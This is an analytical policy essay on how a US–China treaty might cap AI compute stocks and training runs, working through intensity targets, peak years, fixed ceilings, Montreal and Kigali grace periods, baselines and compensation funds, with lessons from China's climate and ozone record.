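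China's best argument is that the United States built its chip stock when there were no limits, and that a freeze would make this advantage permanent. China made the same objection to convergence plans that start from current emissions. The argument doesn't require the United States to owe a debt for accumulated harm. It supports giving China room to grow, but not a higher ceiling for single training runs, since the danger from a model doesn't depend on how many chips its country had before. The argument from present means, the other ground for CBDR, also applies without such a debt.

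A drafter could therefore apply different rules to different uses. The two countries could accept the same absolute ceiling on compute for research, while population could guide how fast each may expand its compute for serving users. Winkler and colleagues suggest something similar for carbon. Under their "formula-plus", negotiators start with a formula and then adjust for national circumstances.

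Equal ceilings on research compute would still leave the United States with far more compute than China for everything else. If the United States has nine units of compute, China has one, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack cites this ratio to reassure Americans, arguing that the United States can safely slow its research because it would keep its advantage in compute. An allowance that let China close the gap would make the treaty fairer by China's measures, but it would also remove one of Washington's main reasons to sign.

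## Choosing the form of the limit: intensity, peak year or fixed ceiling

Once negotiators agree on a fair share, they can write it into a treaty as an intensity target, a peak year or a fixed ceiling. For carbon, Chinese leaders began with an intensity target (emissions per unit of GDP) in 2009, added a peak year in 2014, and have still not committed to a ceiling in tonnes. The intensity target was easy for China to accept because its economy was growing faster than its emissions. Computing power grows far faster than any economy, so a limit on compute per unit of GDP would be one of the harshest a compute treaty could contain.

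### China's pledges since 2009

In November 2009 China's State Council called its first target "a voluntary action based on our own national conditions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s climate pledge raises expectations for Copenhagen summit*. Two months later, a Chinese official told the UN climate secretariat only that the country "will endeavour" to meet it, in a letter quoted by Third World Network. The table adds the later pledges, as reported by the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies and Carbon Brief's *What does China’s new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action?* (2025).

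| Year | Pledge | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | Beaten, with a 48.4% fall by official figures |
| 2015 | Carbon intensity 60–65% below 2005 by 2030; CO₂ to peak around 2030 | Replaced by the stricter 2020 pledge |
| 2020 | Carbon intensity over 65% below 2005 by 2030; CO₂ to peak before 2030; no net CO₂ emissions by 2060 | Intensity behind schedule; emissions roughly flat since early 2024 |
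| 2025 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | Too early to judge; no peak level stated |

Chinese officials tend to set targets they expect to exceed. Wang Zhongying, who heads a government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief that the country's targets are a "bottom line" that policymakers are certain of meeting. China reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity six years early. If officials took the same approach to compute, Beijing would probably open by offering a limit above what Chinese companies could build in time.

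### How emissions grow while intensity falls

Emissions equal carbon intensity multiplied by GDP. If intensity falls by a fraction c over n years while GDP grows at a yearly rate g, emissions change by the factor

(1 − c) × (1 + g)ⁿ

If GDP grows 7 percent a year for 15 years, it rises 2.76-fold. Even a 45 percent cut in emissions per unit of GDP, the stricter end of the 2009 pledge, then lets emissions rise by about half (0.55 × 2.76 = 1.52). They would have stayed level only if growth had averaged about 4.1 percent a year.

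China cut its carbon intensity by more than it had promised. The government's 2021 white paper, as China Daily reported, put intensity in 2020 at 48.4 percent below its 2005 level. But emissions rose by an average of 3.8 percent a year from 2005 to 2018, according to an official article on the State Council's website. That compounds to about 62 percent over the period.

Critics said in 2009 that the target amounted to business as usual, a claim that a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2009) called "demonstrably false". The dispute is still hard to settle because intensity often falls without any climate policy, as factories replace old machinery and services take a larger share of the economy.

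A fast-growing country has good reason to prefer an intensity limit, because nobody can forecast its growth. If China had accepted a fixed ceiling based on 7 percent growth and then grown at 9 percent, it would have had to break the treaty or hold back its industry. Under the intensity pledge, a 45 percent cut in intensity would have let emissions double at 9 percent growth. The risk is a slump, because at 3 percent growth the same cut would have required emissions to fall by about 14 percent.

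Energy security is another reason China's current targets are loose. Mathias Larsen of the London School of Economics interprets them as a hedge that lets the country burn more coal if oil or gas imports fail. The worry was reasonable, since about half of China's imported oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which war effectively closed this year.

### The target China missed

China's government aimed to cut carbon intensity by 18 percent over 2021–25. The cuts in its own annual reports added up to only 12.4 percent, but the five-year plan it published in March 2026 put the fall at 17.7 percent, just short of the target.

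China had changed the measure. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, works out that the new version adds emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making and drops fossil fuels used as raw material for chemicals. Cement output had fallen by 30 percent over the five years, while the use of fuels as raw material had grown by 13 percent a year, so both changes lowered the apparent growth in China's emissions. The revision halves that growth since 2020, from 14 percent to 7 percent. Myllyvirta could not account for about 380 million tonnes of the difference.

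In Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, three energy specialists defend the change. They estimate that carbon intensity fell 13 to 15 percent on the old measure and argue that the new one brings cement and steel processes under a binding domestic target for the first time. They also note that China's emissions inventories, not its five-year plans, determine whether it meets its 2030 pledge to the UN. They may well be right that the new measure is better, but the government adopted it after the five years were over, which changed the result from a clear miss to a near success.

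The current plan requires a 17 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP between 2025 and 2030. Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that this allows emissions to rise by 3 to 6 percent if the economy grows by 4.5 to 5 percent a year. Emissions would have to fall only if growth dropped below about 3.8 percent. Patel (2026) reports in *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?* that, on the old measure, China would have needed a 23 percent cut to reach its 2030 pledge. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Patel that the lower figure was a "quiet recalibration".

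### A peak without a height

China's emissions may already have peaked. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that they have been flat or falling since March 2024. They rose 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, then fell 1 percent in the second and 3.1 percent in the third, which left them 0.5 percent lower for the year to date. The Global Carbon Budget's researchers also expect emissions to fall in 2026, by 0.9 percent, but they estimate that emissions grew slowly in the previous two years, according to *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (People's Daily, 2026).

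Part of this year's fall in China's emissions may not last. Myllyvirta (2026) found in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* that the Hormuz crisis cut transport oil use by 16 percent in the second quarter. Electric vehicles, which made up 67 percent of new passenger cars sold in September, are a more lasting cause. But companies are still building coal power stations at close to a record rate.

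The Chinese government has not said that its emissions have peaked. Its plan requires a peak before 2030 but does not specify the year, the level or the rate of decline afterwards, according to *Beyond the headline targets* (2026), an analysis by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). The 2035 pledge is a percentage cut from that unknown peak, so a higher peak would allow China to emit more in 2035.

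If emissions rise by the 3 to 6 percent that the intensity target allows and then fall by the promised 7 to 10 percent, they would be 1 to 7 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025, assuming all greenhouse gases move in step with carbon dioxide. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) projects a fall of 4 to 24 percent over the same decade under existing policies, so the pledge may add little. The think tank E3G warned that the missing base year could give local authorities a "free pass to increase emissions until 2030". An official who expects the central government to impose a percentage cut later has good reason to approve a coal plant now.

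A peaking pledge can also replace a stricter promise. In 2021 China's government planned for coal use to decline gradually between 2026 and 2030. Its new coal plan sets only a goal of peaking by 2030, again without specifying the level of the peak, as CREA notes.

The 2025 pledge was China's first to require emissions to fall, and Li Shuo called it "a big psychological jump for the Chinese". Under a 2024 policy, a cap on total emissions is due to become China's main domestic target after 2030. China took 16 years to move from its first intensity pledge to its first pledge of an absolute cut, which is longer than compute negotiators will have.

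### The same forms applied to compute

For compute, the three forms would be a limit on compute per unit of GDP, a year in which the stock of installed chips must peak, and a fixed ceiling on that stock. How strict each would be depends on how fast compute grows without a treaty. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, Gan (2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months. Export controls may keep China's growth slower than that, so the last column of the table uses a doubling every year instead. The starting stock is 100, and GDP grows 5 percent a year.

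| Form of limit | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 4 years, if compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 | 1,600 |
| Peak in year 4, no level stated | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 | 1,600 |
| Compute per unit of GDP held constant | 105 | 110 | 122 | 122 |
| Compute per unit of GDP cut 17% over five years | 101 | 102 | 105 | 105 |
| Fixed ceiling at the starting level | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

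Carbon intensity was already falling when China promised to cut it, but compute per unit of GDP rises almost fourfold a year on Gan's assumption. Even holding it constant would limit growth in China's chip stock to the rate of GDP growth, about 5 percent a year, when the stock would otherwise quadruple. If China proposed an intensity target out of habit, it would be offering to nearly freeze its chip stock at a size that Parrack estimates is about a ninth of the American level.

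The limit has a very different effect if the treaty sets one common ratio of compute to GDP instead of holding each country to its own. China's GDP is a little under two thirds of America's at market exchange rates, and the United States has nearly six times as much compute per dollar of output. If the common ratio were today's American one, China could expand its compute almost sixfold before the limit restrained it. China's economy is about a third larger than America's when measured by what money buys in each country, and using that measure would allow a twelvefold expansion. The number of chips China could have would therefore depend on how the two countries settled a dispute about exchange rates.

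A worse flaw of a ratio to GDP is that AI may itself speed up growth. If AI raised growth from 5 to 20 percent a year, the compute allowance would also grow by 20 percent a year, loosening the limit just as AI became more powerful.

A peak year with no stated level would do almost nothing to limit AI compute. Because the stock could quadruple with each year before the peak, a government that promised to peak in four years could first build up to 256 times its present stock, and a 10 percent cut after that would still leave it with about 230 times. By contrast, China could raise its carbon emissions by only a few percent by letting them grow until 2030.

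The fixed ceiling is the form China has resisted longest in climate talks. It doesn't require GDP figures or a forecast, and it is the only one of the three that makes sense for single training runs, since a model from a larger economy is no safer. However, the ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve.

Gan's model gives a reason to limit chip stocks even where a treaty already stops the training of stronger models. In the model's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Chip stocks keep growing during the pause, so two years later the follower would need less than six months. Each government then has less time to respond if the other cheats, so it must spend more on monitoring. After about month 19, monitoring costs the governments more than the agreement is worth to them. The month depends on invented payoffs, but the trend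 is plausible, and slower growth in chip stocks would delay that point.

### A schedule with numbers

A treaty with a fixed ceiling could let both countries' stocks of computing power grow for three years, China's faster, and then hold them constant. The schedule below is in millions of H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. China starts at 1.12 million, its number of known frontier chips with each counted as one H100, and the United States starts at nine times that.

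| | United States | Rise | China | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.1 | | 1.1 | | 9.0 |
| Year 1 | 12.1 | 20% | 2.2 | 100% | 5.4 |
| Year 2 | 13.3 | 10% | 3.4 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Year 3 and after | 14.0 | 5% | 4.2 | 25% | 3.3 |

Each government could point to a gain when defending the limit at home. China's chip stock would nearly quadruple, and the American lead would shrink from 9 to 1 to 3.3 to 1. The United States would still add more chips than China, 3.9 million against 3.1 million. Both would also give up a lot of growth. Without the limit, if stocks doubled every six months, China would have about 72 million chips by year 3 and the United States about 645 million. If they doubled every year, China would have 9 million and the United States 81 million.

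The strongest US objection is that narrowing the compute gap makes cheating more dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The schedule moves the two countries toward equal compute but stops well short of it. China could object that it has four times the US population but would still have less than a third as many chips.

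These ceilings would not replace a limit on single training runs, since even China's present chips could reach the loosest published ban.

The treaty should state the ceilings as numbers of H100-equivalents, not as percentages. If it gave only the percentages, a country that rushed to buy chips before the first count would have a higher ceiling in every later year.

### Ways to game the limit

Buying compute early is the most obvious way to game a limit, and it works against any limit that depends on a future baseline or peak. Negotiators can reduce the incentive by basing allowances on an inventory from before the talks became public.

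Governments can also change what they count, as China did with cement. A government close to its ceiling might decide that chips used only to serve customers are not "AI chips", although its developers could move many of them to research within days. The treaty should therefore define what counts, and if the parties change the definition, they should recalculate the figures for earlier years and the ceilings.

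If the limit counts chips and ignores their performance, a country can keep adding computing power by replacing old chips with better ones. Larsen and Dean would convert every type of chip into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. The ratios would then be open to dispute, because one chip can be faster at arithmetic and another at moving data, and each government will favour the measure that rates its own chips lowest.

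The word "installed" would also let a country store chips in a warehouse and plug them in after the peak year or on the day it left the treaty. Larsen and Dean count spare chips and racks not yet in operation as idle compute. A treaty could go further and count every chip from the day the factory ships it.

A company at its national ceiling could also rent chips in a third country. Larsen and Dean name outside compute as one of the two loopholes that worry them most. Counting rented chips against the renter's country as well as the owner's would close most of this loophole, but some chips would be counted twice.

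## Setting a delay: Montreal grace periods and the Kigali schedule

A treaty can set the same limit for two countries but give one of them more time to meet it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does this for developing countries, so China has to give up the same chemicals as the United States but gets extra years to do it. This has worked better than Kyoto's exemption, partly because each delay had an end date. But a compute treaty could not copy the usual ten-year delay, because a country that doubled its chip stock every year would have about a thousand times as many chips by the end.

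### The ten-year delay

In 1987 governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals. The original version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* set a test for delaying these cuts that any government could calculate. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per head each year could take each step ten years later than developed countries, "in order to meet its basic domestic needs".

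During the delay, a developing country could not consume more than 0.3 kilograms per head. After that, it had to cut its consumption from a baseline of its 1995–97 average or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower.

The per-head ceiling was far too high to restrain China. With 1.1 billion people, China could have consumed about 330,000 tonnes a year, but its CFC production peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ozone layer issues*. In practice, only the baseline limited China, and it did so only after the delay ended.

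### Why China joined in 1991

China turned down the Montreal Protocol's grace period when it was the main concession on offer. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, recounts that China and India refused to sign in the 1980s because they wanted industrialised countries to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The 1987 text only committed governments to "facilitate" aid and access to technology.

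Developed countries had their own reason to reopen the deal. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil during the ten-year grace period could have doubled world CFC production from its 1986 level without any of them breaking a rule.

In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, added a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay, and strengthened the duty to transfer technology. China ratified the London changes on 14 June 1991, according to a British *Speaking Note* on Hong Kong's treaty obligations. Later that month, the British government told Parliament that the treaty's members had welcomed China's decision to join (Hansard 1991). The threat of trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty probably also helped persuade China, but the fact that it joined after the London changes suggests that a delay alone would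 not bring it into a compute treaty.

In London, developing countries also gained a possible way to extend the delay. In the current Article 5, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, governments accept that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" funding and technology transfer. If that help falls short, a country can notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet an obligation. The other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the case. The parties meet once a year, so a similar clause in a compute treaty could let a country double its chip stock before the others could start proceedings.

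### China's dates against its deadlines

The London deal required developed countries to stop producing CFCs by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. Two years later, developed countries moved their own deadline up to 1996, which lengthened the delay for developing countries from ten years to fourteen. In July 2007, China closed five of its last six CFC and halon plants, two and a half years ahead of the deadline, according to UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative*. The closures left CFC production at about 550 tonnes a year, but illegal production of CFC-11 later damaged China's record.

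Industry had meanwhile turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to the ozone layer. Developing countries at first had until 2040 to give them up, but in 2007 governments moved the deadline up to 2030. By 2025 China had to cut both production and use by 67.5 percent. The Chinese government's national plan for the protocol, *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030年）*, matches that figure for production and exceeds it for use, at 73.2 percent. Both cuts must reach 97.5 percent by 2030, and the remainder is mainly for repairing existing equipment.

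Governments moved these dates through a procedure called adjustment. When the parties agree to tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, the change binds every party after six months, without ratification. They aim for consensus but can vote as a last resort, which requires majorities of both developed and developing countries. A compute treaty would need a similar procedure, because its ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improve and ratifying each reduction would take too long.

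### Three schedules for one group of gases

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the older chemicals. They don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. On 15 October 2016, after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda, 197 parties agreed to phase them down, according to IGSD (2016), an American environmental institute. The table follows the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* to this agreement, the Kigali Amendment.

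| | Most developed countries | China's group | India's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second cut | 40% in 2024 | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 70% in 2029 | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
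| Fourth cut | 80% in 2034 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |
| Fifth cut | 85% in 2036 | none | none |

(All cuts are from the baseline. Russia and four other former Soviet states have slightly easier early steps than other developed countries.)

As in the original protocol, China makes its first cut ten years after the United States, but by that year the United States has to be 70 percent below its own baseline. India's group starts later than China and ends lower, at 15 percent of its baseline compared with China's 20 percent. A technology review could postpone the group's freeze by two years, according to *Kigali Amendment*, a guide from the European industry body EFCTC.

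### How negotiators formed the groups

The official reason for India's later dates is heat. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a July draft of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing, explains that some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot countries. The other members of India's group are Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states. But most of Africa is in China's group, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

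The Centre for Science and Environment's *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016), written in the last days of the talks, describes a dispute over baseline years in which China favoured 2020–22 and India 2024–26. Developed countries wanted everyone to accept the earlier years, and used the prospect of early funding and exemptions for hot countries to isolate the governments that held out. Those governments got later dates and possible exemptions as well.

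The Indian research group also calculated how much the amendment would prevent under each baseline, using hypothetical schedules close to the final ones. If every developing country took the earlier baseline, the amendment would prevent about 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If all of them took the later one, it would prevent 51 billion. If only China took the earlier one, it would prevent 59 billion, because China accounted for about 60 percent of developing countries' HFC use. The group was defending India's position, so its numbers deserve some caution, but they show why negotiators could accept a concession to India once China had agreed to the earlier baseline.

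For limits on compute, this is an argument for giving generous delays to almost every country except China. A country with a few thousand chips could have a long delay at little risk, as long as it did not host chips for American or Chinese companies.

### A baseline worth losing money for

For China's group, the baseline is

B = (H₂₀₂₀ + H₂₀₂₁ + H₂₀₂₂) / 3 + 0.65 × C

where H is a country's HFC use in each year and C is its HCFC baseline, the average for 2009 and 2010, all converted to carbon dioxide equivalent. Negotiators added the second term because HFCs would have to replace the HCFCs that countries were giving up.

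Suppose a country's HFC use rises from 60 to 80 to 100 units over the three years, and its HCFC baseline is 40. Its limit is its average HFC use (80) plus 65% of its HCFC baseline (26), which comes to 106, more than it has ever used. The International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) criticises the HCFC term because countries that had already cut HCFCs quickly, often with aid, get credit for chemicals they no longer use.

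The choice of years changed companies' behaviour more. Developed countries' baseline years were already over in 2016, so nobody could influence them, but China's were still four years away. An extra tonne in one of China's baseline years adds a third of a tonne to the country's allowance in each year of the freeze and less after each cut, for a total of about 5.5 tonnes by the end of 2044.

China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) described Chinese producers hurrying to finish HFC plants before the baseline period so that they could compete for quotas. Li Xiaoping (2023), in *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* ("The Quota Fight Is Over"), reported for the *Securities Times* that producers had been selling the common refrigerant R32 for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne when it cost about 18,000 to make. One large producer, Juhua, sold 46 percent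 more HFCs in 2020, but its prices fell by 32 percent and its net profit dropped from 899 million yuan to 95 million. By September 2022, Chinese plants could make about twice as much of the three main HFCs as they had produced in 2021.

The companies were enlarging China's allowance and also competing for shares of it. The draft plan for 2024 quotas from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, would give each producer a quota equal to its average verified output from 2020 to 2022. The ministry could have auctioned the quotas or based them on older figures, which would have removed much of the incentive to sell at a loss. It acknowledged in its explanatory note, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, that producers had kept supply plentiful in the baseline years to raise their quotas.

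### The freeze since 2024

The final plan, released in November 2023, limited HFC production to 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*. It limited domestic use to 905 million tonnes. The ministry at first held back part of the allowance that came from the HCFC term because there was already a glut.

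The freeze has not restrained China much so far. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* puts China's HFC use in 2023 at 769 million tonnes, or 85 percent of the limit, so use could rise by about 18 percent without breaking the treaty. Even after the 10 percent cut in 2029, China could use about 45 million tonnes more than in 2023. CHEAA, the Chinese appliance industry's association, reported that the ministry raised total production quotas slightly for 2026, to 797,845 tonnes of HFCs by weight, mainly to ease supply and stabilise prices for appliance makers.

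China's domestic rules go further than the freeze in some respects. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that the government began to curb production two years before the treaty required it. Since January 2026, the national plan has barred manufacturers from making refrigerators that use HFC refrigerants. Stricter rules for air conditioners and new car models follow in 2029.

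Almost every country in China's group met the 2024 freeze. HFC production and use in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, which the Ozone Secretariat calls a significant achievement. But 2022 was the last baseline year for China's group, so some of the fall may reflect the end of the rush for quotas. One Chinese producer told Li that companies would have no reason to sell at a loss once sales stopped affecting quotas.

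### What a delay is worth in chips

HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, so a few extra years changed the total only moderately. With compute, the same delay could reverse the order of the two countries. If the United States holds still with R times as many chips as China, and China doubles its stock every T years, China catches up after

t = T × log₂ R

For a ratio of 9 to 1, log₂ R is about 3.17, so China would reach parity in 3.2 years if its stock doubled every year, and in 1.6 years if it doubled every six months.

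| China's stock at the end of the delay | Growth | Delay at yearly doubling | Delay at six-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the American stock | 3 times | 19 months | 10 months |
| Half | 4.5 times | 26 months | 13 months |
| Equal | 9 times | 38 months | 19 months |

If China's stock of chips doubled every year, a ten-year delay would let it grow 1,024-fold, to about 114 times the size of the United States' stock. If it doubled every six months, it would grow about a millionfold. Factories could not supply that many chips, but then production capacity, rather than the treaty, would be limiting China's stock.

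Writing a delay in months is risky because China's AI computing capacity could plausibly double every year or every six months. World capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Stanford HAI (2026) gives nearly the same rate, 3.3 times a year since 2022. Chinese companies have grown more slowly, since their share of the world total has been falling. Suppose negotiators expected China's capacity to double every year and gave it 19 months, so that it would end with a third of the American stock. If that capacity doubled every six months instead, China would end level with the United States.

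China's growth also depends heavily on American export rules. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. With only its own chips, China could hardly double its stock every year, so a two-year delay would be worth little to it, but the delay might be worth a great deal if China could buy freely. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, one supplier would need just over a year to deliver the 9 million that China would need for parity.

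Defining the delay by an amount of compute avoids both problems. The treaty could let China's stock grow until it reached, say, 3.4 million H100-equivalents, about a third of the present American stock, or until a final date, whichever came first. Both countries would then know in advance the most China's stock could grow under the delay. The Montreal negotiators also combined a delay with a ceiling, but their ceiling was too high to constrain China. A compute ceiling should be a national total close to what the country is likely to reach, because a generous figure per head would again give China far more than it could use.

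The delay should apply only to chip stocks. For single training runs, even a few months without a limit would work like an exemption.

### Which year to count from

If negotiators tied ceilings to a baseline, each government would want the years that flattered it.

China would have good reason to ask for Kigali's arrangement, which would base the American limit on past years and its own on future ones. Suppose the American baseline were the country's stock at the end of 2026, 10.1 million chips, and China's were the average of its stocks at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. If China's stock doubled yearly from 1.12 million at the end of 2026, its baseline would be 5.2 million, and the American lead would shrink to about 2 to 1. If the stock doubled every six months, China's baseline would be about 31 million, three times the American one.

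The United States would probably prefer a late common baseline date, because its share of the world's chips has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. A baseline at that date would fix a ratio of about 14 to 1, counting only those five American companies. China could reply that any date after October 2022, when Washington imposed broad chip controls, treats the effect of those controls as a natural difference. It might therefore ask to use shares from before the controls, even though it had far fewer chips then.

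American negotiators would also want to count data centres under construction. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set a precedent with a rule, written mainly for the Soviet Union, that let a country add output from unfinished plants to its 1986 baseline. The country had to complete the plants by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption below 0.5 kilograms per head. A compute version would need a much shorter deadline and a limit on the number of chips, because otherwise countries would claim that every planned site was already under construction.

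A rush for chips would be worse than the one for refrigerants. A tonne of refrigerant counts only in the year a company makes it, but a chip bought before the first baseline year counts in all three baseline years, so it raises the ceiling by a whole chip. HFC producers also lost money on every extra tonne, while a company that buys too many chips can use them or rent them out. Chinese buyers would probably order more of the American chips they can get under licence, stockpile memory and turn to smugglers. American companies would bring forward orders from later years, and the two groups would compete for output from the same few factories.

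The rush to buy chips could begin well before anyone signed an agreement. Governments took seven years to get from the first HFC proposals to the Kigali Amendment, and AI compute that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in that time. Fixed ceilings and an inventory dated before the talks would reduce the incentive to rush. The end of 2025 is a reasonable date for the inventory, because Epoch AI has already estimated who owned the world's AI chips then, and the public calls for pacing came nine months later. Both governments could agree at the start of talks that chips bought after that date would count against a country's ceiling but never raise it.

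## Deciding what is given in exchange: money, technology and chips

China joined the Montreal Protocol only after rich countries added money and technology to the treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries, and it has asked them for both in climate talks ever since. In a compute treaty, the obvious thing to offer China would be access to American chips. But Beijing has been turning most of those chips away, and the treaty would also limit them.

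### The condition in Article 4.7

Under Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries carry out theirs on finance and technology transfer. Negotiators had put this condition into the Montreal Protocol in almost the same words two years earlier. Article 4.7 also says that development and ending poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities".

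The clause sets no amount or deadline, and it names no one to decide whether rich countries have paid enough. A developing country can therefore claim at almost any time that rich countries have not met the condition.

China has mostly used the clause as a legal reservation. When it sent its first carbon-intensity target to the UN in January 2010, it wrote that it would act in accordance with the convention, "in particular Article 4, paragraph 7". Before the Copenhagen summit, it had asked developed countries to give 0.5 to 1 percent of their GDP each year, then roughly $200 billion to $400 billion. During the summit, though, vice foreign minister He Yafei said that rich countries were legally obliged to pay but that he did not expect their money to flow to China.

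China acted on climate without waiting for outside finance. It passed a renewable energy law in 2005 and paid for most of its later measures itself. By 2024 it was investing more than $600 billion a year in clean energy, far more than any climate fund could have supplied. Its companies got foreign technology mainly by buying it. The wind-turbine maker Goldwind started with designs licensed from German firms, and solar manufacturers bought foreign production lines. China's pledges under the Paris Agreement don't depend on outside finance either, although many other developing countries have made part of theirs conditional on it.

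Article 4.7 gave China an excuse it rarely needed, because its climate policy served its industry. A compute cap would not serve Chinese industry in the same way, so Beijing would be more likely to use such an excuse. If drafters have to include a clause like Article 4.7, it should state what each side owes and by when. A missed delivery should suspend one named duty, which should never be the ceiling on single training runs.

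### Paying the extra cost of compliance

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund makes a narrower promise and has largely kept it. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up a chemical, which are the extra cost of switching minus any savings. Suppose a factory needs a $3 million production line that works without CFCs. If the owner would have spent $1 million on a replacement anyway and the new line saves $500,000 in running costs, the Fund pays at most $1.5 million. It does not pay for factories built after a cut-off date, which stops companies from building plants in order to be paid to close them.

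Four of the largest grants to China show what the money bought.

| Approved | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $62 million | End the production and use of halons |
| 1999 | $150 million | Close the CFC plants |
| 2011 | $265 million | Start replacing HCFCs in factories that use them |
| 2013 | Up to $385 million | Close HCFC production by 2030 |

These grants add up to $862 million, and China received others. For the CFC plants, the World Bank released the money in yearly instalments after inspectors checked production, and China could lose part of a payment if it exceeded its target. The Fund estimated that the 2013 grant would prevent emissions equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at a cost of about five cents a tonne.

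A compute treaty could copy the instalments and the cut-off date. The cost formula would cover much less, because most of what China would lose under a cap is a chance to catch up, which can't be billed. A fund could count only costs such as installing meters in data centres and moving chips to monitored sites. If those added 1 percent to the price of China's 1.12 million known frontier chips, at about $30,000 each, they would total around $340 million, which is close to the 2013 grant but trivial compared with the value of a lead in AI.

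### How carbon credits rewarded making the gas

The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, paid for results instead of costs. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it kept out of the air, and industrialised countries bought the credits to help meet their own targets. China became the largest seller, with about 60 percent of all credits issued by the end of 2012.

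Nineteen projects, 11 of them in China, earned about half of the credits issued in the scheme's first years by destroying HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

If HFC-23 came to 3 percent of a factory's output, each tonne of refrigerant produced 30 kilograms of it. Burning that gas earned 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each, and cost less than €0.20 per credit, or about €70 in all. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that buyers would pay €4.7 billion for reductions that cost about €100 million, and that producers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

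The payments gave plant owners a reason to make more refrigerant and to run their plants badly, since a cleaner process produced less gas to destroy. To prevent this, the scheme limited which plants could take part and how much output could earn credits. Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market researcher, still found in 2011 that some plants made exactly as much refrigerant as the rules allowed them to claim for, and that two generated less HFC-23 in periods when it earned no credits. The scheme's board then tightened the crediting method, and the EU stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

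The Chinese government took 65 percent of the income from HFC-23 credits and put it in a fund for domestic climate work. This was sensible policy, but it still left the factories with a large profit and also gave the state an interest in the scheme continuing.

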